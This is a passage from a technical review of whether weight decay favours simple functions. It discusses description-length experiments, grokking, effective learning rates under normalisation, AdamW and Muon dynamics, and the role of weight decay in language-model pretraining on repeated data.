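| One kind of bracket | 0.8% | 1.0% | 5.0% | 4.4% |

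In all three tasks, training with either penalty left the network further from the correct solution than training without one. The approximate description length of the weights also rose, for example from 148 bits to about 4,900 for one kind of bracket. But it rose without a penalty too, mostly because the code writes weights as fractions. Any tiny change to a weight turns a simple fraction into a long one, even if the network's predictions barely change.

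### Is the penalty or the search to blame?

Under gradient descent, an L2 penalty moves the network away from the correct solution. A network that matches the true probabilities has the lowest possible expected loss, so the gradient of that loss is zero there. The gradient of the penalty is zero only when every weight is zero, so any positive penalty strength moves the weights. They can shrink without harm while the function stays the same, but shrinking them further makes the predictions less accurate. A better optimiser would not prevent this, because the correct network isn't a minimum of the penalised loss.

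Description length, by contrast, increases when a weight moves from 1/2 to 0.4987. Small steps away from a simple fraction therefore raise the objective, so the correct network can be a local minimum.

The results fit this explanation. In five of the six gradient-descent runs with a penalty, the final network fitted even the training data worse than the golden network did. Without a penalty, the same optimiser stayed close to the golden network and fitted the training data slightly better.

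In the genetic algorithm experiments, L1 and L2 also allowed overfitting. In the weights-only experiment on English, the L2 run found a network that encoded the training data in 50 fewer bits but took 834 more bits to describe. This network is worse under the description-length objective, but the L2 penalty evidently didn't rise enough to outweigh the better fit. A stronger penalty would resist overfitting more, but it would also pull the weights that the correct solution needs harder toward zero.

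The gradient-descent runs used a single penalty strength ($\lambda=1$) and one random seed, so they don't show how good a compromise between these two problems could be. The networks were also very small. A large network may have many ways to compute the same function and could lose less accuracy when its weights shrink.

The network with the shortest description wasn't always correct either. When the architecture could change, the run that minimised description length on strings with two kinds of bracket replaced the golden network with one that was 252 bits shorter but fitted the training data 9 bits worse. If the 9-bit gap grows in proportion to the data, the golden network would need about 29 times as many training strings to have the shorter total description. On the English task, the chosen network was 456 bits shorter than the golden one but gave some correct continuations a probability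 of zero.

### A better objective that training fails to minimise

*Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* describes a description-length objective for transformers that gradient descent can use, and proves that its minimum is nearly as low as any code can achieve. For a transformer with resource limits $R$ and training labels that take $\ell(f)$ bits to state given the function $f$, the guarantee is

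$$\min_\theta L_R(\theta)\;\le\;\min_f\big[K_R(f)+\ell(f)\big]+c$$

Here $L_R(\theta)$ is the total description length for the weights $\theta$, and $K_R(f)$ is the length of the shortest program for $f$ within the time and memory limits. The constant $c$ doesn't depend on the data or on $R$. As the limits grow, $K_R(f)$ falls to $K(f)$, up to a constant. Musat's theorem relates program length to a weight norm up to a logarithmic factor. This result holds up to only an additive constant, but it applies to a different penalty.

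The proof stores a program in extra tokens placed before the input and turns the rest of the transformer into an interpreter. More layers allow more steps of computation, and more tokens allow a longer program. All layers share the same weights, so a longer running time doesn't lengthen the description, and unused program tokens add nothing to its length. Without these two conditions, a naive code would grow with every layer and every token.

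The practical version combines Hinton and van Camp's noisy weights with the adaptive mixture prior of soft weight-sharing, which favours weights that cluster around a few values. The guarantee holds for this version too.

The test task was to compute the parity of a sequence of bits. Transformers usually fail on sequences longer than those in training. The researchers compiled a short program for parity into transformer weights, so they knew that a simple solution existed.

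| Starting weights | Training objective | Bits for the weights | Bits for the training labels | Accuracy on longer sequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Loss only | – | 25 | 56.4% |
| Random | Description length | 2,800,000 | 240 | 60.4% |
| Compiled | Description length | 870 | 0 | 100% |

All three networks classified every training example correctly. The compiled solution's total description is more than 3,000 times shorter than that of the solution training found from random weights, so it scores much better on the objective. Training missed it in this experiment because the search was inadequate, whereas weight penalties can make even a perfect search leave the correct solution.

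A simpler experiment suggests one reason. In a two-layer network trained to copy its input, the mixture prior collapsed into a single peak, although the hand-built solution has several narrow peaks and a much shorter code. Randomly initialised weights have no clusters, so one broad Gaussian plausibly describes them well at first. Once the prior has that shape, it no longer pulls the weights into clusters.

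The guarantee doesn't ensure good predictions at practical sizes, because it applies only to the minimum and the constant may be large compared with a small dataset.

### Memorising first and generalising later

The most favourable evidence for weight decay comes from grokking, in which a network first memorises its training data and does badly on new data, then becomes accurate on new data after much more training. Power and colleagues discovered grokking in networks trained with weight decay on small arithmetic tasks.

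Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, studied it mainly with addition modulo 113. There are only $113^2=12{,}769$ possible questions, and the network learns from some of them. It could store the answers, but there is also a general method based on angles. If a number $a$ corresponds to the angle $2\pi ka/113$ for some whole number $k$, then adding angles automatically wraps around at 113. The network can give each candidate answer $c$ the score

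$$\cos\left(\frac{2\pi k(a+b-c)}{113}\right)$$

which is largest when $c$ is the correct answer. Adding up the scores for several values of $k$ separates the correct answer more clearly from the others. Earlier work by Nanda and colleagues found this method inside trained networks.

Varma and colleagues suggest that memorisation and the general method, adding angles, can both contribute to the same network's outputs. Larger scores for correct answers lower the cross-entropy loss, but weight decay penalises the weights that produce them. A mechanism is efficient if it produces large scores with a small weight norm. The network memorises first because memorisation is quicker to learn. If the general method is more efficient, training can then lower the penalised loss further by strengthening that method and weakening memorisation.

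In a simulation with two fixed lookup tables of adjustable strength, this was enough to produce grokking. When the general table was made less efficient, it never took over. When the network could learn both tables equally quickly, test performance improved from the start.

Efficiency should depend on the size of the training set. The general method already handles new examples, so it needs no larger weights as the training set grows, while memorisation has to store each new answer. Memorisation should therefore be more efficient below some critical size. Varma and colleagues tested this by training networks on random labels, which can only be memorised, and on large datasets, where nearly all of the score came from the general method. The norm needed to reach the same scores grew with the dataset for the memorising networks but not for the generalising ones.

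They also predicted, before anyone had reported it, that a network that had already learned the general method would go back to memorising if trained further on a dataset below the critical size. It did, and its test accuracy fell from near perfect to near zero. They call this ungrokking. It happened at practically the same dataset size for different strengths of weight decay, which also fits the theory, because the strength changes how fast the network shifts between mechanisms but not which one is more efficient.

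Close to the critical size, the two mechanisms should be about equally efficient. Varma and colleagues trained 200 networks on datasets of 1,500 to 2,050 examples, slightly above their estimate of that size. In at least six, test accuracy rose late and ended at an intermediate level, which was 83% in one case. This is weaker evidence, because the theory also allowed for a network to end up using only one mechanism.

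These experiments give good evidence that weight decay can determine which of two ways of fitting the data a network learns, and that it favours the one with the smaller weight norm. But the norm doesn't track program length very closely. Listing 200 answers takes about 1,400 bits, far more than a short program for addition modulo 113, so a learner that preferred short programs would switch to addition well before 200 examples. In these networks, the switch seems to happen at a thousand examples or more.

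Modular addition may also be an unusually simple case, because it has one group of efficient solutions that are learned slowly and one group of inefficient solutions that are learned quickly. Varma and colleagues expect realistic tasks to involve many mechanisms with a wide range of speeds and efficiencies. They also leave open why the general method takes longer to learn. Some versions of that method are much less efficient than others, and they don't establish how the random starting weights affect which version the network finds.

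### Reducing the norm after the data fit

A three-weight model in *The Geometry of Grokking* (2025) shows why the improvement can take so long. The model predicts $w_1x_1+w_2x_2+w_3x_3$ and should learn to add three numbers, but its only training example is $1+1+1=3$. Any weights that sum to 3 fit this example, and the correct weights $(1,1,1)$ have the smallest norm.

With a loss of $\frac12(w_1+w_2+w_3-3)^2$, the gradient is the same for all three weights, so the loss never changes the differences between them. Only weight decay does, and it makes them shrink as

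$$e^{-\lambda t}$$

where $t$ is the training time, measured as the number of steps times the learning rate. The error in the sum shrinks much faster, roughly as $e^{-3t}$. With $\lambda=0.001$, the model fits its example almost perfectly by $t=2$, but the differences between the weights take until about $t=4{,}600$ to fall to 1% of their starting values.

If the true rule were $2x_1+x_2$, the single example would look the same, and weight decay would still lead to $(1,1,1)$, even if training started at the correct weights $(2,1,0)$. Weight decay moved the golden networks away from correct solutions in the same way.

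In *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking*, Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir (2025) prove that a wide class of models goes through the same two phases of training when weight decay is very weak. The weights first move almost as they would without weight decay, until they reach a set of values where the loss is at a minimum. From a time of order $1/\lambda$, they drift within this set in the direction that reduces their L2 norm fastest. Musat cites this kind of norm reduction as a proposed explanation of grokking.

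One experiment used a 20-by-20 matrix of rank 3. The model was a product of two smaller matrices, which allowed a rank of up to 10, and it was trained on half of the entries and tested on the rest. It quickly fitted the training entries, but its rank was too high. Later, seven of its ten singular values shrank towards zero while the other three approached their true values, and the model then predicted the hidden entries correctly too. This is consistent with the representation cost of a two-layer linear network, which is twice the sum of the singular values.

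In another experiment, a network with 100 hidden ReLU units learned from ten points on a curve made of three ReLU functions. It first fitted the points with an irregular curve. Weight decay then removed most of the kinks, and the test error fell. The theorem assumes smooth functions, so it doesn't strictly cover this network, but training appears to go through the same two phases.

In these experiments, weight decay carries out the search that the third premise requires, at least approximately. But the proof guarantees only that training ends near points where the norm can't fall any further to first order, and these may not include the global minimum. It also doesn't guarantee that the test error improves, which depends on whether solutions with smaller norms predict better. And it doesn't apply to classification tasks that a network can fit perfectly, such as modular addition, the standard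 example of grokking, because without weight decay the weights keep growing on these tasks.

### Grokking without weight decay

Grokking can happen without weight decay, as Power and colleagues observed. Varma and colleagues call this the biggest limitation of their explanation, though they say that grokking is slower and often much harder to produce without weight decay. They suspect that gradient descent has other effects that favour efficient mechanisms, and that weight decay adds to them.

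This is plausible in classification, because the cross-entropy loss can favour small norms even without a penalty, as in the low-rank experiments. But with squared error, the gradient vanishes once the network fits the data exactly. Boursier and colleagues say that, as far as they know, grokking in regression requires weight decay.

They also recount work by Liu and colleagues, who produced grokking in image classification and sentiment analysis by combining small datasets, weight decay and large initial weights. Large initial weights let a network fit the data quickly without changing its internal features much, and the resulting network often predicts poorly on new data. Weight decay then has to undo the effects of those weights. The improvement therefore partly reflects how bad the initial weights were, and training with smaller ones might have avoided the delay before the network generalised.

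### Reaching the smallest norm

The final norm could still be far from the smallest possible. In Boursier, Bowditch and colleagues (2025), *Benignity of loss landscape with weight decay requires both large overparametrization and initialization*, the question is how wide a two-layer ReLU network must be before local minima stop being an obstacle. The analysis divides weight space into regions according to which hidden units are active on which training examples. For $n$ examples with $d$ inputs each, nearly all regions contain a global minimum of the penalised loss and no bad local minimum if the number of hidden units is at least on the order of

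$$\min(n^d,\,2^n)$$

apart from a logarithmic factor. Without a penalty, about $n/d$ units are enough to make bad local minima rare. For 1,000 examples with ten inputs each, that is about 100 units, compared with $10^{30}$ when there is a penalty.

This enormous width is necessary for some data, such as inputs that are all perpendicular to each other. With such inputs, each hidden unit stays active on the same examples throughout training, so its random starting weights alone determine which examples activate it. Reaching the smallest norm requires units with particular activation patterns, and the chance that a random unit has one falls exponentially with the number of examples. With 50 positive and 50 negative labels and a million hidden units, training has less than a one-in-a-billion chance of ending at the global minimum, provided that the penalty isn't too strong.

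Random data are less extreme. In experiments with up to 16 examples, few regions contained a global minimum when the network was narrower than the required width, but only around a tenth contained a bad local minimum. The theorem also doesn't establish how far the final norm is above the minimum. If the gap is usually small, missing the exact minimum may hardly matter.

Training can fail in a different way when the initial weights are small, a case the result about width doesn't cover. The same paper constructs datasets whose labels come from a single linear rule. With sufficiently small initial weights and weak weight decay, all the active units line up in one direction, and the network learns almost exactly this rule. With 20 hidden units, the probability of this is at least 99.7%. But a network whose units point in two directions can fit the same labels with a smaller norm.

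Here training misses the minimum of the penalised loss and finds what most people would call the simpler function. Missing the minimum may also have helped Jacot's deep networks keep the correct rank instead of collapsing to a lower one. Good results from training with weight decay therefore aren't evidence that training found the smallest norm.

### When the simplest fit uses the wrong feature

Even a perfect search for the simplest function that fits the training data can find one that fails when conditions change. A standard example is a classifier that separates land birds from water birds. If most water birds in the training photographs appear in front of water, the background is an easy clue, but a classifier that relies on it can mistake a duck on grass for a land bird.

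Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, use description length to predict when a network will rely on such a clue. Suppose a rule $p$ takes $L(p)$ bits to describe, and using it adds $D(p)$ bits per example to the cost of the labels, beyond what is unavoidable. With $N$ examples, an ideal compressor chooses the rule that minimises

$$L(p)+N\,D(p)$$

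With little data, the length of the rule decides. With more data, a rule that predicts better can pay for its longer description.

Their test images are handwritten digits, and the task is to say whether the digit is below or above 5. The shape of the digit determines the answer, apart from some noise. Its colour is a simpler clue but only works in some environments, the different sources from which the images come. A watermark at the edge of the image reveals the environment, but using it means memorising many arbitrary patterns. With made-up costs for three rules, the total description lengths in bits could be:

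| Rule | $L(p)$ | $D(p)$ | 10,000 images | 100,000 images | 1,000,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 100 | 0.30 | **3,100** | 30,100 | 300,100 |
| Shape | 5,100 | 0.05 | 5,600 | **10,100** | 55,100 |
| Shape, colour and watermark | 25,100 | 0.01 | 25,200 | 26,100 | **35,100** |

The compressor switches from colour to shape at 20,000 images and from shape to all three features at 500,000. Between those two dataset sizes, it relies only on shape, the feature that works everywhere. More data helps at first because the colour rule no longer gives the shortest description of the data. Later, more data can do harm because using the watermarks shortens the description further, and the resulting rule may fail in an environment with new watermarks.

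More varied training environments weaken the colour clue, so the switch to shape should come earlier. More watermark patterns make the third rule longer, so the second switch should come later. Marty and colleagues report that trained networks used the features in the same order as an optimal compressor.

This supports the idea that training trades simplicity against fit, but does not show that weight decay is responsible. Marty and colleagues define the length of a rule relative to the learning algorithm, and estimate it with prequential coding, which adds up the learner's error in predicting each new label as its training set grows. A rule is therefore short if the network learns it from few examples, whether or not a short program computes it.

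## What weight decay does in large models

In small experiments, weight decay sometimes moved a network towards the correct function and sometimes away from it. In large models, it is unclear whether the size of the weights matters. If decay helps because functions with small weights predict better, two networks with the same weight norm and training loss should do about equally well, however training reached them. If decay instead helps by changing the steps that training takes, it should be possible to get the same benefit with large weights by changing the steps in some other way. Researchers have tested both predictions, mostly on models much smaller than the largest in use.

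### Decay that isn't a penalty

AdamW, the usual optimiser for language models, updates the weights by

$$w_{t+1}=(1-\alpha\lambda)\,w_t-\alpha\,u_t$$

where $\alpha$ is the learning rate, $\lambda$ the decay setting, and $u_t$ an average of recent gradients, with each weight's gradient divided by its typical size. The decay is called decoupled because Adam's division doesn't apply to it.

Suppose two weights both equal 0.5, and their typical gradients are 1 and 0.01. AdamW's weight decay shrinks both by the same fraction. If Adam were used with a squared penalty in the loss instead, the penalty would shrink the second weight 100 times as fast as the first.

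If the typical gradient size $s_i$ of each weight stayed fixed, the equivalent penalty would be $\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i s_i w_i^2$. But the $s_i$ change during training. They also depend on the labels and the batch size, whereas a learner must fix a prior before seeing the labels.

Loshchilov and Hutter describe a different Bayesian interpretation, which they credit to Aitchison. In this theory, the optimiser tracks the best value of each weight while the other weights change, and weight decay corresponds to an assumption that this best value drifts towards zero between steps. This assumption is about how the weights change during training, so it gives no reason to expect simple functions.

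### Shrinking a normalised layer

Modern networks normalise values between layers. Layer normalisation, for example, subtracts the mean of a layer's values and divides by their standard deviation. If a layer produces 1, 2 and 3, the normalised values are −1.22, 0 and 1.22. Doubling all the layer's weights gives 2, 4 and 6, which normalise to the same three numbers. So for any positive $c$,

$$L(cw)=L(w)$$

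apart from the effect of a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. A squared penalty on such a layer favours smaller weights without favouring any function over another.

The gradient does change. Differentiating both sides with respect to $w$ gives

$$\nabla L(cw)=\frac{1}{c}\nabla L(w)$$

so halving the weights doubles the gradient. Only the direction of the weights, $w/\|w\|$, affects the function. A step of plain gradient descent moves this direction by $\alpha\|\nabla L(w)\|/\|w\|$, and the gradient itself is proportional to $1/\|w\|$. The effective learning rate is therefore

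$$\alpha_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\alpha}{\|w\|^2}$$

For Adam, whose steps don't depend on the overall size of the gradient, a layer's effective learning rate is $\alpha/\|w\|$. Shrinking its weights by 10% raises the effective learning rate by 11% under Adam and by 23% under plain gradient descent.

Differentiating $L(cw)=L(w)$ with respect to $c$ shows that the gradient is perpendicular to $w$. By Pythagoras, every gradient step then makes the weights longer, and without decay the effective learning rate keeps falling. With decay, the growth and the shrinkage eventually balance. If AdamW's updates have length $U$ and are also perpendicular to the weights, which is only roughly true, the balance is at

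$$\|w\|\approx U\sqrt{\frac{\alpha}{2\lambda}}$$

and each step turns the weights by an angle of about $\sqrt{2\alpha\lambda}$. With $\alpha=0.0003$ and $\lambda=0.1$, that is 0.44 degrees. Making the decay ten times as strong leaves the weights 3.2 times as small and makes them turn 3.2 times as fast.

*Weibull Weight-Scale Parameter Evolution under AdamW Training Dynamics* (2026) reports this pattern in a language model, Pythia-70M. As the learning rate rose and fell, the scale of the weights followed a target proportional to $\sqrt{\alpha/\lambda}$. Early in training, though, most of the growth came from updates that pointed along the weights, so the perpendicular approximation doesn't hold in that phase. A norm that follows the learning rate in this way is a poor measure of how complicated the learned function is.

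### Transformer weights that escape the argument

A transformer isn't fully protected by normalisation. In the common design, each layer reads a normalised copy of a running sum and adds its own output to that sum. Halving different groups of weights then has different effects:

| Weights halved | Effect |
|---|---|
| Token embeddings and every matrix that writes to the running sum, all together | None |
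| One layer's output matrix | That layer contributes half as much |
| Query matrices | Attention scores halve, so attention spreads more evenly |
| Output head, which scores the next token | Predictions become less confident |

(The first row assumes a separate output head and no biases. The third assumes that the model doesn't normalise its queries.) Decay on these weights can therefore change the function. Without rotary position encoding, a head's attention scores depend only on the product of its query and key matrices. As in a two-layer linear network, the smallest sum of squared weights for a given product is twice the sum of the product's singular values, so a squared penalty would favour a low-rank product.

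Low rank may not improve test performance much. Galanti, Siegel and colleagues (2025), in *SGD with Weight Decay Secretly Minimizes the Ranks of Your Neural Networks*, again find only a "noticeable, yet marginal" effect. Their result isn't specific to attention, and it favours neither explanation, because the low rank comes from the training steps and accounts for little of the benefit.

### Keeping the benefit without the small weights

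Van Laarhoven (2017), in *L2 Regularization versus Batch and Weight Normalization*, trained a small image classifier on CIFAR-10 with many combinations of learning rate and penalty strength. The network used batch normalisation, which normalises each unit's values over a batch of examples. Test error was roughly constant wherever the effective learning rate was constant. To test the role of the norm, he fixed it at 1 by rescaling the weights after every step. The penalty strength then had almost no effect, except at large values, where the penalty made up a significant part of the gradient. In this network, the penalty acted almost entirely by changing the effective learning rate.

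(For plain gradient descent, he gives the effective learning rate at balance as $\sqrt{\alpha/\lambda}$. His own formula for the norm implies $\sqrt{\alpha\lambda}$, which also fits his finding that the best learning rate is proportional to $1/\lambda$.)

D'Angelo and colleagues trained ResNet-18 image classifiers with the same weight decay but different learning rates, then lowered the learning rate to 0.001 in every run after 250 epochs, or passes through the data. The runs ended with the same training loss and weight norm, and so the same penalised loss, but their test errors differed. Only runs that began with a large learning rate reached the lowest test errors. A small penalised loss is therefore not enough to explain good predictions.

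Their explanation is that decay keeps training noisy. Without decay, a classifier that fits its training examples can keep lowering the cross-entropy loss by increasing its weights, and the noise in SGD vanishes along with the loss. Decay prevents this. They conjecture that the remaining noise acts like an extra penalty on how strongly the network's outputs respond to small changes in the weights. As they raised the product $\alpha\lambda$, this sensitivity kept falling, but test error was lowest at an intermediate value, about 0.005 on Tiny-ImageNet, a dataset of small photographs.

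If the conjecture is right, there is another way to explain how decay could favour simple functions. When small changes in the weights hardly affect a network's outputs, the weights can be rounded coarsely, so the network has a short description in Hinton and van Camp's sense. Decay would favour such networks by maintaining the noise, and the final norm would be a by-product.

### One pass through the data

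Large language models are traditionally trained on most of their text only once, which leaves little room for overfitting, but weight decay still lowers the loss. D'Angelo and colleagues trained GPT-2 models with 124 million parameters on web text for 50,000 steps. Decay settings of 0.1 and 0.3 gave a lower final training loss than no decay, and the gap between training and validation loss was close to zero in all cases.

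A lower training loss could still come from a prior that suits the data, because every batch in a single pass is new to the model. In a further experiment, a model was trained without decay, but with the learning rate chosen at each step so that $\alpha/\|w\|$ matched its value in a run with decay. The new run reproduced the other's entire loss curve, even though its weights didn't shrink. This is strong evidence that the benefit came from the effective learning rate, at least at this model size.

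The match is somewhat surprising, since transformers aren't fully scale-invariant. But D'Angelo and colleagues observed that gradients were still larger when the weights were smaller, as in normalised layers.

The replacement worked only with weights stored in 32-bit precision. In the 16-bit bfloat16 format, the run without decay diverged. In a separate experiment with longer text and a learning rate of 0.001, all three bfloat16 runs without decay failed late in training, while runs with decay were stable. Numerical stability is a good practical reason to use weight decay, but it is unrelated to a preference for simple functions.

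### Batch size, training length and Muon

If one repeats AdamW's update many times, the contribution of the initial weights fades, leaving

$$w_t\approx-\alpha\sum_{k\ge0}(1-\alpha\lambda)^k\,u_{t-1-k}$$

The weights are thus a weighted sum of past updates with a memory of about $1/(\alpha\lambda)$ steps, or 33,000 steps for $\alpha=0.0003$ and $\lambda=0.1$. *Optimizer Memory Schedules for Outscaling the Overtraining Axis* (2026) uses this view and recounts the finding that, for a fixed model size and training length, the best $\lambda$ grows roughly in proportion to the batch size, up to a critical size.

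This fits the memory view well. Doubling the batch halves the number of steps needed to process the same text, so doubling $\lambda$ keeps the memory at the same amount of text. If weight decay acted as a fixed prior, the penalty under plain SGD should stay the same, because the data haven't changed. Under the same prior with AdamW, $\lambda$ should rise by a factor of at most about 1.4, because doubling the batch reduces the typical gradient sizes $s_i$ by no more than that.

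Training length is less informative. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) reports that, with 20 training tokens per parameter, the best weight decay was 0.5 for Llama-style models with 0.5 billion and 1 billion parameters, and 1.0 for one with 4 billion. Longer training lowered the best value. A memory that covers a fixed share of training would explain this, but so would a prior, whose influence should fall as data accumulate.

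The timing of decay is better evidence of how it works. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) finds that a decay setting that falls about elevenfold during training consistently beats a constant one. It also cites 2019 work in which decay under SGD helped early in training but was neutral or harmful later. The minimum of a penalised loss depends only on the final penalty, so a benefit from early decay suggests that decay helps by affecting the course of training.

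Some tuning advice only keeps weight decay and the gradient step in balance, so it is compatible with both explanations. If decay is too strong relative to the gradient step, the weights shrink to zero without learning anything, and if it is too weak, it has no effect. *GQA-μP* (2026), for example, derives how $\lambda$ should change with model size when the code multiplies it by the learning rate, as PyTorch does.

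Muon, a newer optimiser, adjusts each matrix update so that all its singular values are about 1. According to *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026), it takes over AdamW's decoupled decay with a constant $\lambda$. If $m_t$ is the largest factor by which a weight matrix stretches any input, then

$$m_{t+1}\le(1-\alpha\lambda)\,m_t+\alpha$$

so $m_t$ eventually falls to about $1/\lambda$ or less, which is 10 for $\lambda=0.1$. Decay under Muon thus limits how much each matrix can stretch its input, which is different from penalising the sum of squares, and further still from penalising program length. *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* describes the main benefits of decay in language models as stability and a lower final loss. It also looks for a form of decay that keeps the convergence guarantees of training without a penalty. That goal makes sense if decay is a tool for better optimisation,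 but not if its purpose is to change which solution is best.

### Repeating a limited supply of text

The best evidence for weight decay as a regulariser in language models comes from training repeatedly on the same text. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) limited the training data to 200 million tokens of web text but set no limit on compute. With the usual weight decay of 0.1, too many passes over the text made the held-out loss rise, and a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million.

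They then tuned the decay, learning rate and number of passes together for each model size. The best decay was 0.8 for 150 million parameters, 1.6 for 300 million, and 3.2 for both 600 million and 1.4 billion. These values are 8 to 32 times the usual setting. Larger models now did better. Extrapolating to infinite size gives a loss of 3.43, compared with 3.75 for the best model with the usual decay. The tuned 1.4-billion-parameter model matched what the standard method would achieve with 2.09 times as much data.

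If a "regulariser" is simply something that reduces overfitting, this result is hard to reconcile with D'Angelo and colleagues' claim that decay is never useful as an explicit regulariser. But it doesn't show that the weight norm is responsible, because strong decay also changed the course of training. Both training and held-out loss fell slowly at first and rapidly near the end.

Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, measured the trade-off over hundreds of runs with up to a billion parameters. In their simplest formula, repetition adds

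$$P\,R\,\frac{N}{U}$$

to the loss, where $R$ is the number of extra passes, $N$ the number of parameters and $U$ the number of different tokens. Raising the decay from 0.1 to 1.0 cut the coefficient $P$ by about 70%. With only one pass, however, the stronger decay gave a higher loss at every computing budget.

They also trained the model size and number of passes that a more detailed version of their formula recommended for each decay setting. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, so lower is better:

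| Different tokens | Computing operations | Perplexity, decay 0.1 | Perplexity, decay 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 million | $3\times10^{18}$ | 23.38 | 22.93 |
| 250 million | $10^{19}$ | 23.13 | 20.34 |
| 500 million | $10^{19}$ | 18.52 | 18.75 |
| 500 million | $3\times10^{19}$ | 18.16 | 16.63 |

A preference for simple functions should worsen the fit to the training data and reduce overfitting, so this result favours the simplicity explanation more than the single-pass experiments do. But Lovelace and colleagues kept the learning rate fixed, so increasing decay tenfold also cut AdamW's memory to a tenth of its length and should have raised the effective learning rate.

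Very strong decay isn't always necessary with repeated data. Min (2026), in *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on a billion different tokens, five times as many as in the main experiments by Kim and colleagues. With the best batch size, 64 sequences, a decay of 0.3 worked best from one pass through 20. Tuning the decay mattered more for large batches and for smaller datasets. Min suggests that the noise from small batches acts as a regulariser, which would explain why they depend less on decay. This fits the emphasis D'Angelo and colleagues put on noise.

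Min also found a benefit from decay on the embeddings, which many training recipes leave out. Decay lowered the held-out loss from 2.971 to 2.951 when the output head was separate, and to 2.946 when the embeddings and output head shared one matrix. The scale of a shared matrix directly affects how confident the predictions are, so normalisation can't explain away the result. The improvement is small and could still come partly from changes in the effective learning rate.

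Two further results from Kim and colleagues complicate the idea that decay finds the simplest good function. When they averaged the predictions of several models, the best results came from models trained with about half as much decay and twice as many passes over the data, although each model probably overfitted more. An average of many imperfect fits can predict better than a single simple one, much as a full posterior can predict better than its MAP estimate. When they continued training an existing 3-billion-parameter model on mathematical text, decay didn't help. This fits the earlier argument for penalising distance from the pretrained weights instead of decaying towards zero.

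Repeating the matched-learning-rate experiment on limited data would help separate the explanations. This would mean training a model with ordinary decay but setting the learning rate so that the effective rate matched that of a run with strong decay. If the model still overfitted, that would be evidence that small weights themselves help.
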